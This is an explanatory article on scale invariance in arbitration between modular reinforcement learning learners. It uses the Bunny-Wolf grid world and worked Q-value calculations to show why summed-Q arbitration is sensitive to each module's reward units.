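# Scale invariance in arbitration between reinforcement learning modules

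## Agents made of modules, and the arbitrator that picks the action

Modular reinforcement learning builds a decision-making program from several parallel learners, called modules. Each module has its own goal and its own estimates of how good each available action is. The program can take only one action at a time, so an arbitrator uses the modules' estimates to choose one. Scale invariance requires that this choice stay the same when all of one module's estimates are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same constant added to them. Researchers disagree about whether an arbitrator should meet this requirement and what drawbacks meeting it would have.

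### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, a description of whatever matters for the decision, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and takes one action from a fixed list. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A programmer writes the rule that sets the reward and can choose any units for it.

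The agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, not only on the next step. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives the usual formula for long-term reward:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. A common setting is 0.9, where a reward of 1.0 on the next step counts in full and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35. A reward of r on every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 10r when γ is 0.9.

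A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an agent can derive one from Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted future reward that the learner expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues acting. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent needs no further planning and can take the action with the largest Q-value in its current state. During training, it also occasionally takes a random action so that it tries actions it would not choose from its current estimates.

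"Carries on" is vague, and two standard algorithms fill it in differently. Both start from arbitrary Q-values and correct them after every step, moving Q(s, a) a little way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus γ times a Q-value from the next state. Q-learning uses the largest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent goes on to do there. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action that the agent really takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients of the update: state, action, reward, state, action.)

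Suppose a step brings a reward of −0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state offers one action worth 0.8 and another worth 0.2. If the agent takes the second action, the Q-learning target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62 and the Sarsa target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08. Q-learning estimates the return the learner would get if the agent always took the learner's best action next, while Sarsa estimates the return under the policy the agent follows. When one learner controls the whole agent, the gap between the two shrinks as the agent takes fewer random actions. A module lacks that control because the arbitrator may pick an action that suits another module. For this reason, designers who add up Q-values generally use Sarsa.

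### Why designers split an agent

The running example in this literature is a grid world that Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, call Bunny-Wolf world. A bunny moves north, south, east or west on a 5 by 5 grid, and has to find food while avoiding a wolf. When the bunny eats the food, new food appears in another cell. When the wolf eats the bunny, the bunny reappears somewhere else, so there is no final step.

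The bunny can be in any of 25 cells. If its only task were to reach a fixed location, there would be 25 states. The wolf can also be in any of 25 cells, so a learner that has to track both has 25² = 625 states. Adding the food brings the total to 25³ = 15,625. Each new object multiplies the number of states by 25, and the learner needs to experience a large share of them before its Q-values are useful. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

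The FindFood module tracks only the bunny and the food, and the AvoidWolf module tracks only the bunny and the wolf, so each has 625 states. With four actions per state, the two modules together need 5,000 Q-values, while a single learner for the whole problem needs 62,500. The difference grows with the size of the problem. Simpkins also has a version in which the bunny looks for a mate. If the mate can occupy any cell too, a single learner has 390,625 states, while the modular agent needs only a third module with another 625.

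FindFood receives 1.0 when the bunny eats and −0.1 on every other step, to represent growing hunger. AvoidWolf receives −1.0 when the bunny meets the wolf and 0.1 on every other step. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Simpkins and Isbell used, FindFood's discounted return is −1.0 if the bunny never eats again, and AvoidWolf's is 1.0 if the bunny never meets the wolf again.

With smaller tables, each module lacks information that the other has. FindFood has no information about the wolf, so when the wolf eats the bunny, FindFood's data contain an unexplained jump to another cell. AvoidWolf has no information about food, so a bunny controlled by AvoidWolf alone would stay away from the wolf but would not seek food. Neither module represents how much danger a meal is worth, so that judgment has to come from the arbitrator or from whoever set the two reward scales.

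Modularity's appeal goes beyond state counts. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied agents that must keep a set of variables steady over time, much as an animal does with its bodily needs. They compared a single deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) with a modular network that had a separate Q-learner for each variable. The modular agent learned from less experience, needed very little externally imposed exploration, and performed better when conditions differed from those in training. These results cover only one kind of problem, and it suits modularity well because such needs compete constantly and are never permanently satisfied.

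That constant competition also distinguishes modular designs from hierarchical reinforcement learning, a better-known way of dividing a task. Hierarchical methods split a task into successive stages, such as finding the door and then walking down the hall, whereas modules run concurrently. Simpkins gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid other vehicles, respect speed limits, save fuel and keep the journey short the whole time it is moving.

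Simpkins and Isbell also wanted programmers to be able to reuse modules the way they reuse other software, and this is what makes scale a problem. Someone who writes FindFood might add an AvoidWolf module that a stranger wrote for another agent, and leave it unchanged. The stranger might have used rewards of −50 and 5 instead of −1.0 and 0.1.

### Changing the units of a Q-value

Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is an example of a positive affine transformation, which replaces every value Q with aQ + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. The conversion changes the numbers used to report temperatures but not the temperatures themselves.

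If the temperatures on three days are 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, they are 50, 68 and 104 degrees in Fahrenheit. The order of the days is the same on both scales. The gaps are different (10 and 20 degrees in Celsius, 18 and 36 in Fahrenheit), but the second gap is twice the first on both scales. Whether the third day was "twice as hot" as the second depends on the scale, because 40 is twice 20 but 104 is far less than twice 68.

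Ordinal information is the order alone. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps. A positive affine transformation preserves both, but some other transformations preserve only the order. For example, squaring the three Celsius figures gives 100, 400 and 1,600, which keeps the order but makes the second gap four times the first instead of twice.

Suppose one module has Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 for three actions, and a second module has 1.0, 0.1 and 0 for the same actions. Both rank the actions in the same order, but the middle action is nearly as good as the best one for the first module and nearly as bad as the worst one for the second. An arbitrator that receives only the rankings cannot distinguish these modules, but it can if it also receives the relative sizes of the gaps between Q-values, whatever units each module uses.

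Ordinary programming choices produce transformations of this type. If a programmer writes FindFood's rewards as 10 and −1 instead of 1.0 and −0.1, every correct Q-value becomes ten times larger. If the programmer instead adds 0.1 to every original reward, so that hunger gives 0 and a meal gives 1.1, every correct Q-value rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. All three versions of FindFood describe the same problem, though for the last one this depends on the task never ending. In a task that can end early, a bonus on every step would make longer runs more attractive and could change the best policy.

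When a learner works alone, multiplying its Q-values by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which action has the highest value. If Q(s, north) is larger than Q(s, south), then aQ(s, north) + b is larger than aQ(s, south) + b for any positive a. These changes also don't affect ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Some agents instead explore by choosing actions with probabilities that depend on the size of the gaps between Q-values. Multiplying their Q-values by ten reduces exploration during learning unless the programmer adjusts a setting called the temperature to match, but the action with the highest value stays the same.

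With two modules the protection is gone. Suppose the arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the largest total, and suppose that in some state the food lies to the north and the wolf is also somewhere in that direction. The figures here are made up for the example:

| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
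| South | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

On the original scales, the bunny goes north and eats. Multiplying AvoidWolf's values by ten makes it go south instead. The scaling would make no difference if AvoidWolf were acting alone, since it would pick south in both cases. But it increases the gap between AvoidWolf's values for the two actions from 0.2 to 2.0, while FindFood's gap stays at 0.4. Any factor above 2 would change the bunny's choice.

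Adding a constant to a module's values doesn't change which action a summing arbitrator picks. If every AvoidWolf value goes up by 5, both totals go up by 5 and north still has the higher one. So only the multiplier matters, and two programmers working separately have no reason to choose the same one.

### From adding values to doubting the sum

The idea of putting several reinforcement learners inside one agent predates the dispute about scale. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) had a set of "selfish" Q-learners compete directly for control of a single robot. He started from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, which gave one robot several control systems, more than one of which could run it alone.

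The later dispute is mostly about additive arbitration as described in two 2003 papers. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described an agent in which each module has its own reward function and sends the arbitrator a Q-value for every action. The arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the largest sum. They presented this as an improvement on designs in which modules only recommend an action, and they reported that the agent reaches the globally optimal policy if the modules learn by Sarsa.

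The other paper was Sprague and Ballard (2003), *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*. Earlier methods had found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged them, which can produce a bad policy even when each one is good on its own. Sprague and Ballard had the modules learn together, each in the context of the whole task. The "GM" in their algorithm, GM-Sarsa, stands for "greatest mass", another name for picking the action with the largest summed Q-value. Simpkins and Isbell treat the algorithm as equivalent to Q-decomposition. Bunny-Wolf world derives from a test problem in the GM-Sarsa work.

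Sprague and Ballard also used GM-Sarsa to schedule eye movements, and other groups used it or similar algorithms to control robots, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and steer interactive stories. Simpkins and Isbell point out that in all of this work a single team wrote all of an agent's modules, and so could give them comparable reward scales from the start. This partly explains why summing worked for these projects, and it makes their success weak evidence about what happens when the modules come from different sources.

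Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, objected in principle to adding up the modules' values. In partial programming, the programmer writes some of the behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. They argued that additive methods treat the modules as parts of one shared goal, when modules in real programs may have conflicting goals. Adding up their values then assumes a common unit that nobody has supplied. They compared the arbitrator's job to an election, and used a theorem from social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences, to argue that no arbitrator can have every property one would reasonably ask for. They proposed a "benevolent dictator" instead, a special module with the authority to decide, but did not give an algorithm for it.

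Simpkins and Isbell restated the argument in 2019, after a first version in Simpkins's dissertation. They explicitly included scale invariance in the list of properties and called it crucial because it would let programmers combine modules with incomparable rewards. They also supplied the missing algorithm, in which an arbitrator with its own reward learns which module to put in charge in each state.

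Later work has used both designs. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same requirement, that an agent should be able to combine modules written separately, whose scales may not match. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the modules to include hand-written rules and logic, and tries two sorts of arbitrator: a hard selector, like Simpkins and Isbell's, which runs one module at a time, and a soft selector, like Russell and Zimdars's, which weights the modules.

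## What scale invariance requires and what information it leaves

Scale invariance is a condition on the arbitration function, the rule that maps the modules' Q-values to the selected action. Call the function f and the modules' Q-values Q₁ to Qₙ. Then f is scale-invariant if

f(a₁Q₁ + b₁, …, aₙQₙ + bₙ) = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ)

for all positive numbers a₁ to aₙ and all numbers b₁ to bₙ. Each module has its own a and its own b, and the same pair applies to every Q-value in that module. The multipliers have to be positive because a negative one would turn a module's best action into its worst, and zero would erase the differences between actions.

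Simpkins and Isbell state a slightly narrower requirement, the "ability to scale any module's Q-values without affecting the arbitrator's choice", which covers multiplication but not added constants. An arbitrator that discards any action worth less than 80% of a module's best meets their requirement but not the full one. If FindFood's best action has a value of 0.8 and another has 0.62, the arbitrator discards the second because it is worth only 77.5% of the best. Multiplying both values by ten doesn't change that ratio, but adding 1.0 to both raises it to 90%, and the arbitrator keeps the action. The version of FindFood with 0.1 added to every reward has this same shift in its Q-values, so the full condition has to include added constants.

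The equation is easy to satisfy unless the arbitrator must also behave sensibly. An arbitrator that always sends the bunny north satisfies it, and so does one that always takes FindFood's best action, since that action is the same in any units.

### The bunny, the wolf and the factor of 7.5

Summed-Q arbitration, the rule of Russell and Zimdars, fails the condition. Simpkins shows how with a small calculation. A bunny, a wolf and some food are in a row from left to right. The bunny can go left or right, and the outcome of each move is certain.

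For FindFood, going right brings a hunger penalty of 0.1 and leaves the bunny one step from a meal worth 1.0, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8. Going left brings the same penalty and leaves the bunny a step further back, where it can return to a position worth 0.8, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. For AvoidWolf, Simpkins uses 0.5 for a safe step and −1.0 for meeting the wolf. Going right is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.4, and going left is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

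| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | FindFood × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 6.2 | 7.15 |

On the original scales, the bunny goes left and lives. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten makes it go right, and the wolf eats it. Multiplying them by k makes it go right whenever 0.8k − 0.4 > 0.62k + 0.95, which simplifies to k > 7.5.

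The thesis misprints FindFood's value of going left as 0.72 instead of 0.62, as its own scaled figure of 6.2 confirms. With 0.72, the choice would flip only above a factor of about 16.9, so multiplying by ten would leave the bunny safe. The 0.5 for a safe step also doesn't match AvoidWolf's stated reward of 0.1. With 0.1, AvoidWolf's values become −0.8 and 0.19 and the threshold drops to 5.5, so the example still works. All these figures ignore most of the future, and the threshold of 7.5 applies to this calculation, not to Bunny-Wolf world in general.

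The threshold is 7.5 because AvoidWolf's values for the two actions differ by 1.35, which is 7.5 times the 0.18 difference between FindFood's. Only the ratio of the two multipliers affects the choice, so dividing AvoidWolf's values by ten has the same effect as multiplying FindFood's by ten. In their experiments, Simpkins and Isbell instead multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten. In the state above, the bunny would still go left, but by a wider margin (10.12 against −3.2). In other states, this scaling can make the bunny too cautious, so that it passes up food it could safely have eaten.

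Humphrys used the same effect to search for good combinations of his competing learners. He trained each learner once, with a reward of 1 for its event, and then multiplied the finished Q-values by different factors. This left each learner's suggested action unchanged but made the learner stronger or weaker in the competition for control, so he could adjust the balance without retraining. In Simpkins's example, the multiplier is not tuned deliberately but depends on who happened to write the module.

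### Weaker and stronger demands

Summed-Q arbitration does meet some weaker demands. One asks only that added constants make no difference:

f(Q₁ + b₁, …, Qₙ + bₙ) = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ)

A sum meets this, as the earlier example with AvoidWolf showed. It also meets a demand with one multiplier shared by all modules:

f(aQ₁ + b₁, …, aQₙ + bₙ) = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ)

Invariance to a common multiplier is enough for a team that writes all its modules in the same reward unit and later changes that unit, but not for modules from different sources, each with its own multiplier.

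Summing requires the modules to share only a unit, but some other rules also require a shared zero point. For example, a cautious arbitrator might find the lowest Q-value that any module gives each action, then take the action whose lowest value is highest. In the bunny's state, the lowest value is −0.4 for right and 0.62 for left, so the bunny goes left. Multiplying all the modules' values by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, wouldn't change that choice. But adding 2 to AvoidWolf's values alone raises them to 1.6 for right and 2.95 for left. The lowest value for right is then FindFood's 0.8, while the lowest for left is still 0.62, so the bunny goes right and walks into the wolf.

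A stronger requirement than scale invariance allows each module a new multiplier and a new constant in every state. This requirement does not follow from reward incomparability, the assumption that one unit of one module's reward has no known worth in units of another's, because a programmer who rescales a reward function applies the same multiplier in every state.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, raises a similar question. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes that a positive affine transformation of a reward leaves the preferences it implies among courses of action unchanged. The paper measures how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible under a given reward, and warns that shortfalls under rewards with different scales are not comparable. A shortfall of 5 under one reward may be no worse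 than a shortfall of 0.5 under another. This is a good reason to give each module its own multiplier, but not to change that multiplier between states, because the problem arises only when comparing different rewards, and each module has only one.

This is visible in the Q-values, because each one depends on the values of the next state. FindFood's 0.62 for going left is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, where 0.8 is a value from the next state. If someone multiplied the next state's values by ten and left this state's alone, the sum would be −0.1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.1 instead of 0.62. To make the two equal again, the programmer would have to write a different reward, with different trade-offs between eating now and eating later.

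Suppose AvoidWolf's best and worst actions differ by 1.35 beside the wolf and by 0.01 at the far side of the grid. The first gap is 135 times the second in any units. An arbitrator can use this ratio under scale invariance but not under the stronger demand. For example, it could divide each module's Q-values by that module's largest gap across all states. This satisfies scale invariance, since multiplying all of AvoidWolf's values by ten also multiplies its largest gap by ten. It fails the stronger demand because multiplying only the values at the far side of the grid would change the result there.

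The difference disappears for an arbitrator that receives only the Q-values for the current state and applies the same function in every state. If such an arbitrator ignores every multiplier and constant, it can't detect changes in them between states, because it has no values from other states to compare, so it automatically satisfies the stronger demand. In designs like Russell and Zimdars's, modules report a value for each available action at each step, so the arbitrator is of this kind unless it keeps a record of earlier reports.

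### From rewards to Q-values

Programmers choose the units of rewards, while the condition concerns Q-values. The earlier rescalings of FindFood follow a general rule for discounted tasks that never end, which *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves in one line for any policy. If every reward r becomes ar + c, then Q becomes

aQ + c/(1 − γ)

This result is elementary enough that the University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026), for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, includes the translation and scaling of rewards as an exercise. It holds only if the discount factor stays the same. Two strangers may also have picked different discount factors, and scale invariance does not protect against that mismatch. Changing a module's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of distant rewards much more than that of near ones, so it is not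 an affine transformation and can change which action is best.

The formula for the constant also fails in an episodic task, one that can end. Suppose a bunny is beside its burrow. Entering the burrow brings a reward of 1.0 and ends the task, while each step of waiting outside brings 0. Entering now is worth 1.0 and entering after one step of waiting is worth 0.9, so the bunny should go in now. If the programmer adds 0.2 to the reward on every step, entering now is worth 1.2 and waiting one step before entering is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28. Waiting forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0, so the best policy is now to stay outside forever.

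The bonus added 0.2 to the short run, 0.38 to the longer one and 2.0 to the endless one, so no single b describes the change. A scale-invariant arbitrator may well react to the bonus, and should, because the bonus changes the module's goal. Multiplying the rewards is still harmless in episodic tasks, since it multiplies every sum by the same number however long the run lasts.

Programmers also make non-affine changes to rewards that leave the goal intact. In potential-based shaping, the programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For FindFood, the potential could be −0.1 times the number of steps to the food. From three steps away, a move towards the food then adds 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = 0.12 to the reward, and a move away adds 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.06. These additions can speed up learning because the module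 gets feedback before it first finds food.

The hints cancel out over a long run because each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. This leaves −Φ(s), the potential of the starting state with its sign reversed, here 0.3, for every action. (If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Shaping therefore shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, but that amount differs between states. An arbitrator that uses values from one state at a time and ignores added constants makes the same choice with or without shaping. One that compares, say, FindFood's best value here with its best value elsewhere may not, even if it satisfies scale invariance, because the equation at the start of this section covers one constant per module, while shaping produces one per module and state. Arbitrators that use only the gaps between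 actions are unaffected in both cases.

*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies transformations of the reward that preserve advantages, where the advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state under a given policy. One such transformation makes the reward equal to the advantage. If the policy is optimal, the best action in each state then gets a reward of 0 and every worse action gets a negative reward. A FindFood module transformed this way would have no positive reward for eating, although its goal would be the same. The sign of a reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a module's goal is to reach something or avoid it.

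Some changes to a reward leave the Q-values unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such changes, including some where the reward depends on which state a move leads to. If a jump lands the bunny on either of two cells with equal probability, safe rewards of 1 and 1 give the same average as a gamble between 2 and 0, and so the same Q-value. According to the paper, anything derived from a Q-function is also unaffected by these changes. An arbitrator that works from Q-values alone therefore can't distinguish the safe jump from the gamble.

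### Rescaling while the modules are still learning

So far the Q-values have been fixed. In practice the modules learn while the arbitrator chooses actions, and those actions determine what the modules learn next. A small early difference could therefore change the agent's later behavior. For modules that store their Q-values in a table and learn by Sarsa, transforming the rewards doesn't cause such a difference if the arbitrator is scale-invariant and the initial Q-values are transformed in the same way.

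To see why, imagine two runs of the same agent with the same random events. In the second run, each module's rewards are ar + c instead of r, and its initial Q-values are aQ + b, with b = c/(1 − γ). Both runs start in the same state. The arbitrator is scale-invariant, so it picks the same action in both, and the world moves to the same next state, where the arbitrator again picks the same action. The Sarsa update in the first run is

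Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate, the share of each error that the module corrects. To keep the letters apart, write m for the multiplier here. The bracket in the second run is

mr + c + γ(mQ(s′, a′) + b) − (mQ(s, a) + b) = m[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] + c − (1 − γ)b

The last two terms cancel because b = c/(1 − γ). The correction is therefore m times the one in the first run, so the new Q-value is m times the first run's new Q-value, plus b. The same relation between the two runs holds at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

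For example, if the learning rate is 0.1, the current value 0.5, the reward −0.1 and the next value 0.8, then the target is 0.62, the error is 0.12 and the new value is 0.512. The second run multiplies the rewards by 10 and adds 1, so b is 10. The current value is now 15, the reward is 0 and the next value is 18. The target is 16.2, the error is 1.2 and the new value is 15.12, which equals 10 × 0.512 + 10.

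The same argument works for ε-greedy exploration and for Q-learning, since the largest value in the next state is still the largest after the transformation. It does not work for summed-Q arbitration with unequal multipliers. Once a different action has the largest sum in the second run, the bunny has different experiences. Because Sarsa learns from the actions the agent takes, the modules then end up with Q-values that are not rescaled versions of the originals. Replacing FindFood with a scaled-up version can therefore change what AvoidWolf learns, even though AvoidWolf's code is the same.

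The condition on the initial values is easy to violate. Simpkins's pseudocode starts every table with random values, and a programmer who multiplies the rewards by ten is unlikely to multiply those as well. The initial noise is then ten times smaller relative to the rewards, and the first few choices may differ. Starting every value at zero avoids the problem for multiplication but not for added constants. With FindFood's original rewards, an action that fails to find food drops slightly below zero, so the module favours untried actions, which are still at zero. If the programmer sets hunger to 0 and a meal to 1.1, the task is the same, but the failed action stays at zero and the module no longer favours untried ones. Repeated updates gradually remove these effects, but a short training run may end first.

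Neural networks, the kind of module Gupta and colleagues want to combine, cause more lasting trouble. Many training programs use gradient clipping, which caps the size of each change to the network in fixed units. With a cap of 1 on the errors in the table above, the error of 0.12 would be unchanged, but the error of 1.2 would be reduced to 1, making the new value 15.10 instead of 15.12.

Even without clipping, ordinary gradient descent treats the two scales differently. If one network's Q-values are ten times another's because its last-layer weights are ten times larger, its errors are also ten times larger. The correction to the earlier layers is proportional to the error times the last-layer weights, so it is a hundred times larger, although the earlier layers of both networks should change equally. The derivation is exact for tables. With deep modules, an invariant arbitrator removes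 one source of dependence on reward scale, but the training procedure may introduce another.

### What an invariant arbitrator can still use

A scale-invariant arbitrator can use exactly the features of the Q-values that stay the same under every allowed transformation. The easiest way to find these features is to rescale each module's Q-values by subtracting the lowest one in the state, then dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

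With only two actions, rescaling sets the better one to 1 and the worse one to 0. FindFood's 0.8 and 0.62 become 1 and 0, and AvoidWolf's −0.4 and 0.95 become 0 and 1, so the two modules now have equal and opposite preferences. Each module still ranks the actions in the same order, but the rescaled values no longer show that AvoidWolf's gap between the actions was 7.5 times FindFood's.

In a second state, FindFood's values are the same but AvoidWolf gives 0.94 to right and 0.95 to left because the wolf is far away. On the standard scale, this state is identical to the first. A scale-invariant arbitrator that knows only the current Q-values must therefore choose the same action in both, so the bunny either gives up a meal to avoid a negligible danger in the second state or walks into a wolf standing next to it in the first. To behave sensibly in both states, the arbitrator needs more information,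 such as AvoidWolf's values in other states or, if it learns which module to trust, the state itself.

A third action adds information, because affine transformations preserve the ratio of the gaps between values. In the example from Section 1, one module has values of 1, 0.9 and 0, and another has 1, 0.1 and 0. Both are already on the standard scale, and no affine transformation turns one into the other. Keeping the top value at 1 and the bottom value at 0 requires a to be 1 and b to be 0, which leaves 0.9 unchanged. The gap from worst to middle is nine times the gap from middle to best in the first module, and one ninth of it in the second.

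The ratio has a meaning that doesn't depend on units. Since Q-values are expected sums, a 90% chance of taking the best action and a 10% chance of taking the worst is worth 0.9 to the first module, the same as its middle action. For the second module, a 10% chance of the best action and a 90% chance of the worst matches the middle action. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change these percentages.

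The number of reward levels has a similar effect inside a single learner. If a module has one reward for a good event and a lower one for everything else, every choice of the two numbers is an affine transformation of 1 and 0, and in a continuing task they all lead to the same policy. With three levels, changing one reward while keeping the others fixed can switch the policy, as Humphrys shows in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*. Suppose the best event is worth 1, a good event is worth some number between 0 and 1, and everything else is worth 0. One action brings the good event on the next step, another brings the best event two steps after that, and everything later is equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best event has a discounted value of 0.81. The module should take the good event if it is worth 0.9 and wait for the best one if it is worth 0.5. The middle reward's position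 relative to the other two is therefore part of the goal, and affine transformations of the rewards preserve it.

FindFood has 625 states and four actions, which makes 2,500 Q-values. Scale invariance removes one multiplier and one constant for the whole table. This leaves 2,498 independent numbers, and the size of a gap in one state can still be compared with the size of a gap in another. If the constant may differ between states, as with potential-based shaping, 1,874 numbers are left. If the multiplier may differ as well, each state keeps two numbers, for a total of 1,250. A ranking keeps only the order of the actions in each state, which is one of 24 possible orders (more if ties are possible).

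Two kinds of information are lost in all these cases. The first is the absolute level of a Q-value, including its sign. An arbitrator that vetoes any action with a negative value would stop the bunny from going right, because AvoidWolf gives that action −0.4. If AvoidWolf's programmer had added 0.05 to every reward, the value would be 0.1 and the arbitrator would not veto the action. The second is the size of one module's gap compared with another's. To use this, an arbitrator must know how many units of one module's reward count as much as one unit of the other's, and the Q-values don't contain that exchange rate.

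## The view that module rewards cannot be compared

Summed-Q arbitration adds the modules' Q-values together, so one unit of FindFood's reward counts as much as one unit of AvoidWolf's. Q-values contain no exchange rate between modules, so this one comes from the units that the programmers happened to choose. Bhat and colleagues consider this a mistake, as do Simpkins and Isbell. In their view, each module's rewards are consistent with one another but cannot be compared with another module's. For example, FindFood's numbers determine whether a meal now is better than a meal in three steps, but neither module's numbers determine how many meals would make up for one encounter with the wolf.

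### One goal or several

The objection that Bhat and colleagues raised to summing applies to modules with separate goals, not to modules that share one.

Suppose a company wants a delivery robot to earn as much profit as possible. A designer splits the profit into two rewards, one for payments received and one for the cost of electricity, both in dollars. Expected sums add up, so under any given policy

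Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

where Q is the value for profit as a whole. Adding the modules' values is then simple bookkeeping, as long as both modules estimate returns under the policy that the robot follows. This is the setting in which the result of Russell and Zimdars applies. If someone multiplies the electricity reward by ten, the company's goal has changed to one in which electricity costs ten times as much, and the robot ought to behave differently.

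These two modules can still favor different routes. A faster route may bring in more payments but raise electricity costs, and the arbitrator can weigh one against the other because both are in dollars. The amounts are comparable because the designer started with one reward and divided it.

When different people write FindFood and AvoidWolf, there is no overall reward to start from. A program can add the two rewards, but the sum defines a goal that nobody specified. Simpkins and Isbell therefore object that additive methods "implicitly require a global, monolithic reward signal".

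Bhat and colleagues argue that separate goals describe real problems more realistically, especially in partial programs. The published applications offer little support for this so far, because a single team wrote all the modules in each one. The claim is mainly about software that people want to be able to write.

### From incomparability to invariance

The argument for scale invariance starts from the fact that multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten doesn't change its goal. It does change how large those rewards are relative to AvoidWolf's, so that relative size can't be part of either module's goal.

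If two sets of Q-values describe the same goals in the same situation, the arbitrator has no reason to treat them differently and should select the same action for both. Each programmer chose a multiplier and a constant without consulting the others, so this condition, called scale invariance, must hold for every combination of multipliers and constants.

A rule that violates the condition selects different actions for two descriptions of the same goals. In Simpkins's example, summing sends the bunny left with FindFood's original rewards, but when those rewards are ten times larger, it sends the bunny right, into the wolf, and the bunny dies. In the original units, the exchange rate between the modules' rewards has changed from 1:1 to 10:1. Neither programmer chose either rate, and nothing in the modules favours one over the other, so the arbitrator's comparison is unjustified.

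Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, make a similar argument about people who have different reward functions but need a single policy. Doubling one person's rewards would not change what that person would do alone, but it may change which policy has the highest total reward across people. They add that an observer who infers rewards from behaviour cannot tell a reward function from its positive affine transformations. The observer therefore has no evidence about which scale to use when adding rewards together.

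This last point is weaker for modules, because a programmer can read in FindFood's source code that a meal gives a reward of 1.0. But the code doesn't show how much of AvoidWolf's reward that 1.0 is worth.

### Replacing a module

Simpkins and Isbell call modules composable if programmers can reuse them without modification. But under summed-Q arbitration, programmers can't choose a module's rewards without knowing the rewards in every other module. Simpkins describes replacing AvoidWolf with a new version whose rewards are several times higher. Even if the new version is better at avoiding wolves, the bunny will almost stop looking for food.

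If the new module's rewards are ten times too large, the programmer can divide its Q-values by ten and leave the other modules alone, so replacing one module doesn't require retuning the rest. But the programmer has to know what number to divide by, and the right number depends on the agent as well as on the module.

Simpkins's dissertation gives an example in which the bunny's overall task is to live long. If the bunny can't starve, the best policy is to avoid the wolf and ignore the food. If it starves after a few steps without eating, a meal may be worth some risk. FindFood and AvoidWolf could be identical in both cases, but the right exchange rate between their rewards would differ. Even someone who wrote AvoidWolf carefully could not set the right scale in advance, because it depends on bunnies they have never seen. This is the strongest form of the argument for composability because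 it doesn't depend on anyone having been careless.

Simpkins and Isbell also tested the effect of mismatched scales. They trained a bunny with GM-Sarsa, once with the original rewards and once with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by ten. At regular intervals they paused learning and measured the bunny's average score per step. A step scored 0 if the bunny met the wolf, 1.0 if it found food and 0.5 otherwise. The bunny with mismatched rewards settled at a lower average score.

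The original rewards, however, fit this score exactly:

| Step | Score | Sum of original rewards | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither food nor wolf | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Food | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Wolf | 0 | −1.1 | −10.1 |

Dividing the original sum by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives the score in all three cases. (The table leaves out steps on which the bunny finds the food and meets the wolf at once.) A bunny that maximises the original sum therefore also maximises the score. After the multiplication, a meal still adds 1.1 to an ordinary step, but meeting the wolf subtracts 11. One encounter with the wolf now counts as much as ten missed meals in the sum but only one in the score, so a lower score is expected. The experiment confirms that summing is sensitive to scale, but it can't show how badly matched the rewards of independent authors would be in practice.

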